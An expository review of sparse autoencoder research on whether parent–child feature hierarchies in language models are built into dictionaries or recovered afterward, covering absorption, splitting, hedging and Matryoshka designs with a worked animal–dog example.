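# Feature hierarchies in sparse dictionaries: built in during training or recovered afterward

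## Sparse dictionaries, parent and child features, and where a hierarchy could come from

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. In a language model, these parts often look like topics, words or spelling patterns, and some look like general and specific versions of one another. For example, one unit may respond to mathematics and others to algebra and geometry. Researchers arrange such units into trees in two ways. Some build parent–child structure into the SAE's architecture or training loss, which gives a built-in hierarchy. Others train a flat dictionary, an SAE with no built-in relations among its units, and infer the structure afterward, which gives a recovered hierarchy. Both methods can produce a plausible tree, but that tree may reflect the larger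 network, the text that network processed, or the SAE itself. The main question is which method gives better evidence that the tree reflects the larger network.

### Activations and the autoencoder

For every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, each layer of a language model computes a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, the activation vector. Most work on SAEs starts from the linear representation hypothesis. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, put it, concepts correspond to nearly orthogonal directions in the space of activations, so that an activation is a sum

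a = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + bias,

where each fᵢ is the unit-length direction of one feature and cᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most features on most inputs. A model can hold more features than it has dimensions if it lets the directions overlap slightly. This is superposition, and it is the reason for the autoencoder: with overlapping directions, no single coordinate of the vector stands for one concept.

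The SAE's encoder computes z = ReLU(E(a − b) + c), where E is a learned matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decoder computes a reconstruction, â = Dz + b. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) distinguish a "latent", the unit in the SAE, from a "feature", the concept in the model, which a latent may or may not represent. Much of the argument over hierarchies depends on the difference between the two.

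Reconstruction alone would not pick out a useful dictionary, since a dictionary with more latents than dimensions can reproduce the same vector in endlessly many ways. The training loss therefore also rewards sparsity. In the classic version it is

‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

the squared reconstruction error plus a constant λ times the sum of the latent activations (the L1 penalty). What researchers actually want to keep small is L0, the average number of latents active per input, but L0 changes in jumps and gradient descent needs something smoother. The substitute has a cost. Suppose that an input is exactly one feature at strength 1, and that one latent of unit length points along it. The loss is then (1 − z)² + λz, whose minimum lies at z = 1 − λ/2 and not at 1. The penalty shrinks every activation toward zero.

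Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty and used a TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 directly at k, avoids the shrinkage, and in their tests reconstructed activations better at equal sparsity. They scaled it to 16 million latents on GPT-4. They also noted that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could place a latent at every point of the space and reconstruct everything perfectly, with no structure at all. So low error and high sparsity do not establish that the latents match the model's features, let alone that relations among latents match relations among features.

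### The animal and the dog

One small example will serve throughout. Let "animal" be a parent feature with unit direction u and "dog" a child feature with unit direction w, where u and w are orthogonal. Animal is present on 20% of inputs and dog on 5%, and dog never occurs without animal. Leaving all other features aside, there are three kinds of input:

| Input | Share of inputs | Activation |
|---|---|---|
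| no animal | 80% | 0 |
| an animal other than a dog | 15% | u |
| a dog | 5% | u + w |

Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on a close relative of this set-up, with a parent on 25% of inputs and a child on 5%. The desired dictionary has two latents with decoder directions u and w. Both are active on a dog input, and L0 is 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.25. But a k = 1 dictionary with one latent along u and another along u + w also reconstructs every input exactly, and its animal latent is inactive on every dog input. This is absorption, which the sparsity term encourages. The parent–child relation in the data is the same for both dictionaries.

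### Three meanings of "parent"

The literature uses "parent" and "child" in at least three senses, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

Chanin and colleagues define a hierarchy in the activation sense, where the parent feature must fire every time the child feature fires. In their main example, the word "short" always brings with it the feature "starts with S". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) turn this implication into a score for pairs of latents, called activation coverage here, which is the share of the child's activations on which the parent is also active. For a dictionary with latents along u and w, the coverage of dog by animal is 100%, and the coverage in the other direction is 25%, because three animals in four are not dogs. This asymmetry gives the link its direction. Grandien and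 colleagues also require the child to be more specific in meaning than the parent, and they let a child have several parents, so their hierarchy is strictly a directed graph without cycles.

In the directional sense, the child's vector contains the parent's. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derived this from how a concept's vector should affect a model's outputs. The last layer of a language model scores each token by the inner product of the context vector with that token's "unembedding" vector. Adding a multiple of an animal vector to the context should make animal words likelier without changing the odds of "dog" against "cat", since otherwise the vector would represent something besides being an animal. This is possible only if every animal word has the same inner product with the animal vector and every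 other word has an inner product of zero with it. The child's vector therefore equals the parent's vector plus a refinement orthogonal to it.

In the example, Park and colleagues would call u + w the dog vector and w the refinement. Chanin and colleagues would call w the dog feature. The activations are identical under both conventions, but the cosine between "animal" and "dog" is 0.71 under the first and 0 under the second. The result of a test that compares decoder directions to find parents therefore depends on which of the two vectors the SAE learned.

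The computational sense is stricter because it requires the network's later processing to treat the child as a case of the parent. If the model links animals with breathing, that link should reach dogs through the animal representation, so removing u from a dog's activation should weaken it. Correct answers about dogs are not enough to show this, because a network could store "breathes" separately for every species and have no working parent. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) studies property inheritance by testing whether four language models extend an invented property, being "daxable", from a category to its members. Because the property is invented, the models cannot answer from stored facts. Their judgments correlated strongly with both category membership and the similarity between the nouns, and the subspaces responsible for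 the behaviour carried both kinds of information. So even when a causal test succeeds, a model may be extending the property to dogs partly because dogs resemble other animals.

None of the three senses guarantees another. In a corpus where dogs appeared only in veterinary records, "dog" would imply "veterinary record" in the activation sense, even though a dog is not a kind of record. A dog vector might contain u even if later layers do not use it. The animal–dog example satisfies the activation sense by construction, and the directional sense if "dog" means u + w. It does not specify any later layers, so it leaves the computational sense open.

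### Where a tree could come from

Text is the least obvious source, and it contributes in two ways. The training corpus shapes the network's weights, and the sample of text on which researchers run the SAE determines which latents they see active together. Nava and Wyart (2026) study the effect of the training corpus in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They measured how often pairs of words occur near each other and compared this with the words' distance in WordNet, a hand-made database that arranges nouns from general to specific. Co-occurrence fell roughly exponentially with distance. They proved that, on a regular binary tree, this decay alone makes the main axes of variation among word vectors separate the broad branches first (plants from animals) and then the finer ones (birds from fish). The pattern appeared in word2vec, a simple embedding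 method based on co-occurrence, and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, both well above a baseline with shuffled labels. Their co-occurrence model also reproduced the near-orthogonality that Park and colleagues had found.

The hierarchy is present in Gemma's vectors, but this result weakens the inference from geometry to mechanism, because word statistics can produce the geometry in a system with no special machinery for categories. A tree that appears equally well in plain co-occurrence counts would be evidence that the text is its source. So would a tree that changes when researchers swap the sample of text but keep the network and the SAE fixed. Grandien and colleagues give an example from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. One of the recovered parents covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, whose images have little in common but whose captions share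 the word "pool".

If the hierarchy comes from the network, a relation learned on some concepts should carry over to others, and editing the parent's representation should change what the model does. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested both predictions without an SAE. They fitted linear maps between the representations of a child ("Osaka") and its parent ("Japan") in the middle layers of four Llama and Qwen models. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. They then edited the child's activation, subtracting the direction for one parent and adding that for another, and checked whether the model now preferred the new parent. On organisms, the maps for Llama 3.2 3B picked the right parent 90% of the time and the edits succeeded 65% of the time;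 for Qwen3 14B the figures were 80% and 12%. A failed edit may only mean that the edit was poor, but the Qwen result shows why decoding a parent from a representation is not enough to establish that the network uses it. Even the successful edits don't establish a hierarchy in the computational sense, since they change which parent the model names but not what it infers from that parent.

The remaining possible source of a hierarchy is the dictionary method. One sign of this is that the tree changes when only the SAE changes. Grandien and colleagues trained several kinds of SAE on the same CLIP embeddings and built a graph from each by the same co-activation rule. A flat TopK dictionary gave a graph of about 2,100 latents and 3,000 links. A matching-pursuit SAE, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next, gave an empty graph. Because CLIP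 was the same in both cases, the presence or absence of a tree is weak evidence about the network. Another sign is that the tree still appears when the network is untrained. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) gives a reason to check for this, because its finding suggests that a dictionary may score well on interpretability while reflecting little of what the network learned.

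### What training guarantees cannot be evidence

If an SAE's architecture lets a child latent activate only when its parent does, activation coverage will be 100% on a network with a rich hierarchy, on an untrained network, and on random noise. Full coverage is equally likely whether or not the network has a hierarchy, so it is not evidence for or against one.

The H-SAE of Muchane and colleagues illustrates the difference. It combines a high-level SAE with small lower-level "expert" SAEs, one for each top-level latent. Grandien and colleagues found that its parents and children were consistently active together, as the design requires. They also found that the children were hardly ever more specific than their parents, measuring specificity by how similar a latent's activating images were to one another. The second result is the informative one because the design does not fix specificity.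 A built-in hierarchy can therefore still provide evidence through the properties its training does not fix: which children end up under which parents, whether they are more specific, and whether the network responds to edits along the links.

A property found after training can be evidence if the procedure would not have produced it anyway. This condition is easy to fail. An animal latent that is active on 20% of inputs will cover about 20% of the activations of any unrelated latent by chance, and a latent active on 95% of inputs will look like the parent of nearly every other latent. Similarly, if researchers keep only links with high coverage, the high coverage they then report is mostly a result of their threshold.

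The usual remedy is a null model: data or a network without the structure in question, run through the same procedure. The dispute over Park and colleagues' geometry shows that the null model must be chosen carefully. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of their work, found the same orthogonality for nonsense categories and for random, untrained unembeddings. A language of six tokens, a to f, with mutually orthogonal unit vectors shows why. If we call the first three tokens "bleggs" and call token a a kind of blegg named a "lant", then on the scale set by Park and colleagues' definition, the blegg vector is the average (a + b + c)/3 and the lant vector is a. The inner product of the blegg vector with the difference between the two is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so the predicted orthogonality holds exactly even though the hierarchy is arbitrary. According to the critique,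 the relation should hold approximately in real models, which have far more tokens than dimensions.

A null that shuffles the parents would not reveal this. If the lant is assigned to the rubes instead, the same inner product becomes −1/3, so the test separates true parents from false ones even in the invented language. The comparison detects only that the lant is on the experimenter's list of bleggs. A test on held-out words is harder to pass. A blegg vector estimated from a and b alone has an inner product of zero with c, so it cannot identify c as a blegg. Park and colleagues ran this test on 593 noun categories in Gemma 2B. For most of them, the vector estimated from some of the words did identify the others, and the effect disappeared when they shuffled the unembeddings. This result is evidence that the network encodes the categories, and the orthogonality adds little to that evidence.

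## How a flat dictionary can hide a real hierarchy

The held-out test on Gemma's noun categories suggests that a network can encode a hierarchy. Even so, a flat dictionary of its activations may contain no pair of latents that looks like a parent and its child, mainly because of the pressure toward sparsity. The animal–dog example is small enough that we can calculate this effect exactly.

### Two codes for a dog

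The faithful dictionary has the decoder directions u and w. A dog is represented as u + w, so both latents are active at strength 1 and the L1 penalty is 2. The absorbed dictionary has the decoder directions u and (u + w)/√2, the second scaled to unit length. On a dog, only the second latent is active, at strength √2. The first latent fires only for other animals.

Both dictionaries reconstruct the inputs exactly, so only sparsity distinguishes them. The faithful dictionary has an L0 of 0.25. The absorbed one has an L0 of 0.20, because it uses a single latent on the 20% of inputs that contain an animal. Other animals appear in 15% of inputs and dogs in 5%, so the average L1 penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.15 + 0.05√2, or about 0.22. The L1 comparison requires decoder directions of unit length because, as Dorrell (2026) points out in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, training could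 otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by lengthening the decoder directions and shrinking the activations.

| | Faithful dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | u and w | u and (u + w)/√2 |
| Average L0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| L1 cost on a dog | 2 | 1.41 |
| Coverage of the dog latent by the animal latent | 100% | 0% |
| Cosine between the two decoder directions | 0 | 0.71 |

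The last two rows show the evidence a researcher would use to infer a tree after training. A search for latents that fire together finds the link in the faithful dictionary but misses it in the absorbed one. A search for similar decoder directions does the reverse. A researcher who does not know which kind of dictionary training has produced therefore cannot tell which result to trust.

Combining coverage and cosine helps only partly. In the absorbed dictionary, coverage is zero, below the 15% or so expected by chance, which together with a high cosine is a hint of absorption. But siblings can produce the same pattern. If cats also have their own latent, along (u + c)/√2, then the cat and dog latents never fire together and their cosine is 0.5. The cosine is also symmetric, so it cannot show which of two latents is the parent.

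### Why training arrives at the absorbed code

Chanin and colleagues tested whether an SAE learns the sparser code. They placed four features in orthogonal directions in a 50-dimensional space, one present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, and trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then let one of the rare features occur only when the common one did, keeping its overall rate at 5%. The common feature's latent then did not activate when the rare feature was present, and the rare feature's latent pointed along the sum of the two. The SAE still recovered the two features outside the hierarchy perfectly. Only the dependence between the two features had changed, so it must have caused the different result.

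Their proof shows why gradient descent can easily reach absorption. Let the child's decoder direction be w + δu, and let the parent latent's activation on a dog be 1 − δ. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)u + (w + δu) = u + w, which is exact for every δ from 0 to 1. In their version, the L1 penalty on a dog is 2 − δ, which falls from 2 to 1 because they let the child's direction grow longer than 1. With unit-length directions, the penalty is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to √2. In both cases, each small step toward absorption lowers the loss. When δ is between 0 and 1, both latents fire but the parent is weaker than it should be. This is called soft absorption, and SAEs in their toy experiments converged to it when the parent's strength varied or the child sometimes occurred alone.

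Absorption can still occur without the L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues also trained a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents active per batch of inputs, on twelve features including one parent and one child. It absorbed the parent too, because using one fewer active latent for the pair leaves another available to reconstruct something else.

Dorrell generalizes the result. In an optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty, no latent fires only while another is active, unless their directions coincide. As in the δ argument, tilting the child's direction toward the parent's requires the parent latent to fire slightly less whenever the child fires. This is possible if the parent is always active at those moments, but if the child sometimes occurs alone, exact reconstruction would need a negative activation from the parent latent, which the ReLU rules out. Trained SAEs may not reach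 this optimum. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) found neither full recovery nor merged features in 200 SAEs trained on nested synthetic features.

Real SAEs can still satisfy the condition. Dorrell checked 3,700 latents from an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, some 14 million ordered pairs, and found no violations on the kind of web text used in training. Violations appeared when he ran the same SAE on French or German Wikipedia or on code, and they tended to be hierarchical. On French text, a latent for French loan words in English fired widely, including every time a latent for "as" or "like" fired, even though comparison words are not a kind of loan word. In code, a latent for stray spaces and indentation became the "parent" of one that represents islands and beaches in ordinary web text.

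A perfect coverage score is therefore an unreliable sign of hierarchy in a flat L1 dictionary. If training went well, strict implication should be absent on the training text even when the network has a hierarchy, and it can appear on other text where there is no hierarchy of meaning. The theory doesn't apply to every flat dictionary, or to links with high but imperfect coverage, such as the thousands Grandien and colleagues found in a TopK SAE.

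### First letters in Gemma

In spelling, the correct hierarchy is known. For example, "short" belongs under "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of a word and collected the activations at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the first letter from the activations, and looked for the SAE latent most closely aligned with the probe. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

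In one SAE on layer 3, one latent seemed to be a good detector of "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1). But it did not fire on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. The "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

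The researchers then tested causation by setting latents to zero. Zeroing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other latent did. The effect disappeared when they first removed the probe's direction from the latent. So Gemma was using the parent's information on this word, but in the dictionary that information was inside the child latent. This is stronger evidence of a hidden parent than the cosine alone, because it connects the missing activation to the model's output.

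The cosine of 0.12 is far below the 0.71 in the animal–dog example, which assumes that u and w contribute equally. In the same two-vector picture, a cosine of 0.12 means the child's own part is about eight times as long as the part it shares with the parent. Chanin and colleagues found that most absorbing latents had cosines of about 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. A search that accepted only clearly similar decoder directions would miss them.

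To measure how often this happens, they took the words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents for the letter fired. A word counted as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest causal effect on the answer and its direction was at least slightly aligned with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe correctly assigned to the letter. It rose as SAEs became wider or sparser, and some absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs that they trained on other models. The measure undercounts absorption because it omits cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the parent fires weakly.

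*Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, a replication by Jakub Dvořák, measured absorption in 16,000-latent SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The mean rate was 3.2%, ranging from 12.7% at an L0 of 22 to 1.0% at an L0 of 445. On this measure, complete absorption by a single latent affects a minority of words, but it is much more common in very sparse dictionaries.

Dvořák also compared the causal measure with a newer one that skips the causal test and measures only how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes. When the property was whether a word is capitalized, the newer measure flagged 12% of 130 words, compared with 3% for random directions. The causal measure flagged none of 727. This is one person's result on one property, but it shows how a latent can contain part of a parent's direction even if the network doesn't rely on that latent for the parent.

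### When the parent splits

Feature splitting is closely related to absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as the case where the set of inputs that activate a broad latent in a small SAE is roughly the union of the sets that activate several narrower latents in a larger SAE, with little overlap between the narrower sets. In the same terms, absorption means that the parent latent is inactive on some inputs that belong to the child concept.

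In Gemma Scope, Chanin and colleagues found one latent that fired on words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another that fired on words beginning with a capital "L". A classifier using both latents identified the letter clearly better than one using a single latent. The parent feature is easy to reassemble here because it is present whenever either latent fires. Absorption is harder to repair because the exceptions are scattered across latents for individual words, and you can't tell from the main latent that they exist.

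Dorrell traces splitting and absorption to the same condition. If each kind of animal has its own latent, the latents never fire together, and an L1 penalty does not push training away from this arrangement. Absorption is then a case of splitting in which one latent covers "none of the other kinds". In the fully split version of the example, each species has a direction of the form (u + wᵢ)/√2 and no animal latent remains, but u is still present as the component all the species share.

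In one of the best-known cases of splitting, an SAE had a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger SAE instead had separate latents for digits, letters and encoded ASCII characters. Dorrell argues that the network probably still has a general base64 feature, since dictionary learning splits hierarchies whether or not the network keeps the general concept. A missing parent latent is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the parent feature.

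### Too few latents

So far the dictionary has had room for both features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied what happens when it does not. Suppose the animal–dog SAE has a single latent. If it points along u, it reconstructs other animals perfectly but loses w on every dog, for an average squared error of 0.05. The direction with the lowest error is about u + 0.30w, which reduces the error to 0.035. With this compromise, called hedging, the latent reconstructs dogs better than before and other animals slightly worse.

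In the experiment, the parent was active on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%. The trained latent contained the child at about a quarter of the parent's strength, close to the calculated 0.24. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this mixing, because the child occurs only when the parent does, so including it never makes the latent fire more often.

The dictionary's width thus determines which error the same hierarchy produces. With one latent, the animal latent includes part of the dog feature, and with two, it fails to activate on dogs. Narrowing the dictionary worsens hedging, which comes from the reconstruction term, while widening it worsens absorption, which comes from the sparsity term. A Matryoshka SAE, which must also reconstruct its input from small nested parts of its dictionary, makes much the same tradeoff between the two errors.

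Hedging also needs less structure than absorption does. When two features were correlated but each could occur without the other, a one-latent SAE mixed them if the sparsity penalty was low, while a two-latent SAE separated them perfectly. When the features tended not to occur together, the single latent included a negative component of the second. A mixed direction in a narrow dictionary may therefore reflect ordinary correlation in the text. A gap in a parent latent's activity is more specific to hierarchy. The 2024 absorption paper suggests using such gaps to find parents, by looking for latents whose encoder contains a negative component of the child but whose decoder does not. Hedging alters both the encoder and the decoder, but the paper notes that other things could cause such a mismatch.

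The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly, by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the parts that the new latents now represent. The researchers measured how far the old decoder directions moved within the space of the new ones, beyond what random directions would show and compared with a copy given the same extra training but no new latents. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below, and it did not reach zero even at 65,536. In a separate test they added a single latent, which came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of that direction tracked the "rel" attribute, which web pages use for linking style sheets and other files. The two features are plausibly parent and child, and in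 the narrower dictionary the child was represented only as part of the parent's latent.

### A price at which the children disappear

A large enough penalty on active latents can also remove the children, regardless of width. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large the penalty must be in a simple model. A family has a shared direction u, and each child has the direction u + αwᵢ, where the wᵢ are orthogonal to u and to one another and α is the size of the part specific to each child. When k children are active at once, the input is their sum, ku + α(w₁ + … + wₖ). The loss is the squared error plus λ for every active latent, so λ penalizes L0 rather than L1.

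A child-only dictionary uses k latents and reconstructs the input exactly, at a cost of λk. A parent-only dictionary uses one latent at strength k. It misses k orthogonal pieces of length α, so it costs α²k + λ. The parent-only code is at least as good when α²k + λ ≤ λk, or λ(k − 1) ≥ α²k. For two or more active children this gives the threshold

λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1).

The threshold is 2α² for two children and approaches α² as the number of children grows. With a single active child, the condition becomes 0 ≥ α², which is never true, so the parent-only code is never preferred.

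Zhang and colleagues call the parent-only outcome "parent absorption", which is nearly the reverse of absorption as Chanin and colleagues use the word. In *HiPACE* the parent absorbs the children, while in the first-letter study a child absorbs the parent. An appendix to *HiPACE* notes this difference and states that the theorem does not predict the first-letter kind. The theorem's child-only dictionary already has the parent's direction inside every child, as in the fully split version of the animal example. The theorem therefore compares two dictionaries that both hide the hierarchy. It leaves out the faithful code, which has one latent for u and one for each active wᵢ. That code needs k + 1 latents for an exact reconstruction, so its loss is always λ higher than that of the child-only code.

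The theorem's predictions held in all 30 synthetic settings that Zhang and colleagues tried, with errors of at most 5.3%. But that check computed the loss of each code directly, so it mainly confirms the algebra. Trained TopK SAEs are a better test. They switched codes within one step of the predicted sparsity level in 12 of 16 settings. The four exceptions all had families of 16 children, and there the SAEs kept both parent and child-specific latents. The theorem applies less widely to ordinary taxonomies, where usually only one child is active at a time. A word that names a dog, for example, seldom also names a cat. With only one active child, no L0 penalty gives the parent-only code the lower loss.

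## Training that orders features from general to specific

In a flat dictionary, the animal latent can stay inactive on dogs without increasing reconstruction error, because the dog latent can supply the missing direction. The Matryoshka SAE discourages this by sometimes requiring the animal latent to reconstruct a dog without the dog latent, so that staying inactive would increase the error. It is one of several designs that arrange latents in an order or in levels without assigning a parent to any of them.

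### Nested dictionary sizes

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, choose a list M of dictionary sizes that ends with the full dictionary. The SAE computes its latents once for each input. For each size m in the list, it then forms a reconstruction âₘ from the first m latents only, and the training loss adds up the errors:

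Σ ‖a − âₘ‖², summed over every m in M.

A small extra loss term keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive. Every reconstruction uses the earliest latents, but only the largest uses the last ones, so training tends to put widely useful directions first.

In the animal–dog example, let the sizes be 1 and 2, so that the first latent must also reconstruct every input alone. In the faithful dictionary, the animal latent alone leaves an average squared error of 0.05, because it misses w on dogs. In the absorbed dictionary, the animal latent does not fire on dogs, so it misses all of u + w, which has a squared length of 2, and the error is 0.10. With both latents available, both dictionaries have zero error, so the nested loss is lower for the faithful dictionary. A sparsity penalty still favors absorption, but it would have to be large to outweigh the difference in reconstruction error.

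Bussmann and colleagues saw the same contrast in a small language model trained on children's stories. A 300-latent SAE had a latent for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a 1,000-latent SAE, the closest matching latent did not fire on "Lily" because a separate latent fired on that name instead. A 25,000-latent Matryoshka SAE had latents for individual names and also a latent for female names that had no such exceptions.

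A larger test used dictionaries of 65,536 latents trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with nested sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. It compared these with six flat designs trained on the same data. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, against 0.49 for a flat BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per letter on average, compared with three for the flat SAE. It explained slightly less of the variance in the activations, 70% against 72%.

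The flat SAE's absorption rate is far above the 3.2% average that Dvořák measured in Gemma Scope dictionaries, but those dictionaries were narrower, and Bussmann and colleagues used a benchmark with a modified absorption measure. The absolute rates therefore mean little on their own, and the tenfold gap between two dictionaries trained alike is better evidence that the nested loss reduces absorption.

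The same benchmark includes three tests of how well latents isolate concepts:

- **Sparse probing** takes the single most relevant latent for each of 35 yes-or-no tasks, on subjects such as professions and sentiment, and trains a classifier on it. The Matryoshka SAE beat the flat BatchTopK SAE at every sparsity level.
- **Spurious correlation removal** starts with a classifier trained on biased data, in which nurses, for example, are always women. Researchers zero the latents for gender and check whether the classifier now identifies the profession. The Matryoshka SAE beat all six flat designs.
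- **Targeted probe perturbation** zeroes the latents for one class and checks that only that class's classifier gets worse. The Matryoshka SAE again beat all six.

These results are only indirect evidence about hierarchy. None of the tests examines a pair of latents, and the two erasure tests measure effects on added classifiers rather than on Gemma's own output.

Bussmann and colleagues also trained small SAEs on the decoder directions to measure how much the directions are made of shared parts. For the largest dictionaries they compared, these small SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the flat dictionary's directions and 42% in the Matryoshka dictionary's. Less absorption should produce this difference, since a dog latent no longer has to include a copy of "animal".

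The strength of the ordering depends on settings the researchers choose. When Bussmann and colleagues used three levels instead of five, or gave the small levels less weight, absorption rose toward that of the flat SAE. Using ten levels reduced absorption slightly more than using five, but it worsened reconstruction and made the latents less interpretable. Gemma was the same throughout, so the number of intact parent features in a dictionary depends partly on how the dictionary was trained.

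### Nested sparsity levels

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, developed a different design under the same name. Their SAE can use the whole dictionary at every level, and the levels differ in how many latents may be active. It reconstructs each input from the strongest latent, then from the strongest two, four, eight and so on, and the loss is a weighted sum of the errors. They tried equal weights and weights that favor the sparser levels.

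The latents that count at one level are always among those that count at the next, but only for a given input. A latent may be the strongest on one image and the fiftieth on another, so no latent has a fixed place in the order. This matters for absorption, as the animal–dog example shows:

| Average squared error | One latent | Two latents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested sizes, faithful dictionary | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
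| Nested sizes, absorbed dictionary | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Nested sparsity, faithful dictionary | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Nested sparsity, absorbed dictionary | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With nested sparsity, a dog input can activate whichever latent reconstructs it best. The absorbed latent along u + w reconstructs it perfectly, so absorption lowers the loss in this example.

Zaigrajew and colleagues offer a test they call progressive recovery as evidence of hierarchy. They reconstructed CLIP's image embeddings from only the strongest latents, then gradually added more. The reconstruction kept improving, while TopK SAEs trained with 32 or 64 active latents stopped improving soon after reaching that many. But the loss directly trains their SAE to improve in this way, and the test does not check whether the strongest latents are the most general. For example, an image of a dog could activate "dog" most strongly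 and "animal" second.

Grandien and colleagues compared nested sparsity with nested sizes on CLIP, using their co-activation rule to build a graph from each. The nested-sparsity graph had about 3,300 latents and 6,200 links, with over 1,100 latents at the third level or deeper. One branch ran from birds to chickens to roosters, hens and eggs, although it also put angels under birds. The nested-sizes graph had about 1,700 links and 1,000 latents, almost none of which were below the second level, and its children were more specific than their parents about as often as expected by chance.

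The graph and the table concern different things, so they need not conflict. At its levels with many active latents, the nested-sparsity SAE uses latents that a sparser code would leave out. In the version by Zaigrajew and colleagues that favored sparser levels, about 17% of the latents (roughly 1,000 of 6,144) were active on an average image. This density gives latents more opportunity to fire together, whether or not they are parent and child. The depth of the graph is therefore weak evidence about CLIP unless a null model shows how much overlap to expect at that density. Soft absorption also remained in both designs.

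### Hedging in the small levels

With nested sizes, each small level is a narrow dictionary, so it hedges by mixing part of one feature into another feature's latent. The faithful dictionary in the animal–dog example has a total error of 0.05. If the first latent instead points along u + 0.16w, and the second adds what is still missing on dogs, the total falls to about 0.042. The animal latent now contains part of "dog", so it reconstructs other animals slightly wrongly at both levels.

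Zhang and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in their theory of families with a shared direction. The average input contains the children's directions as well as the parent's, so they had to add an assumption to conclude that the smallest level aligns with the parent. Under that assumption, adding one child's part reduces the squared error by α² but adds a penalty of λ, so the children disappear once λ exceeds α². This threshold is lower than a flat dictionary's, which is α²k/(k − 1), so a nested loss may protect the parent but make the children easier to lose.

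Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. In their study of hedging, Chanin and colleagues therefore gave each level's loss its own weight, so that the two errors could cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level produced a nearly perfect dictionary. The method worked less well when the children accompanied the parent 2%, 20% and 50% of the time. At the best single weight, 0.17, the parent latent still hedged toward the most common child, and the rarest child partly absorbed it.

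On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues trained dictionaries with five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and made each level's weight a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. With a multiple of about 0.75, which gives the smallest level a weight of 0.32, the dictionaries outperformed both the flat and the standard Matryoshka SAE on probing, targeted perturbation and feature splitting, and absorption stayed low. Spurious correlation removal worked better at higher multiples, which the researchers could not fully explain. They suggest learning a separate weight for each latent.

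Bussmann and colleagues tried stopping the larger levels from influencing how the smaller, inner ones train. This reduced absorption at low L0 but worsened results on probing and spurious correlation removal. Chanin and colleagues treat that design as equivalent to putting infinite weight on the inner level, which should make hedging worst.

### When the child comes first

A nested loss protects a parent only if the parent's latent comes before the child's. Latents are ordered by how much error their directions remove, not by how general they are. That amount depends on a direction's frequency and the square of its strength. In the standard example, "animal" contributes 0.20 × 1² and "dog" only 0.05 × 1². If the dog part were three times as strong, so that a dog input was u + 3w, it would contribute 0.05 × 3² = 0.45, more than twice as much as "animal". The best single latent would then point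 roughly along u + 2.1w, which is mostly "dog".

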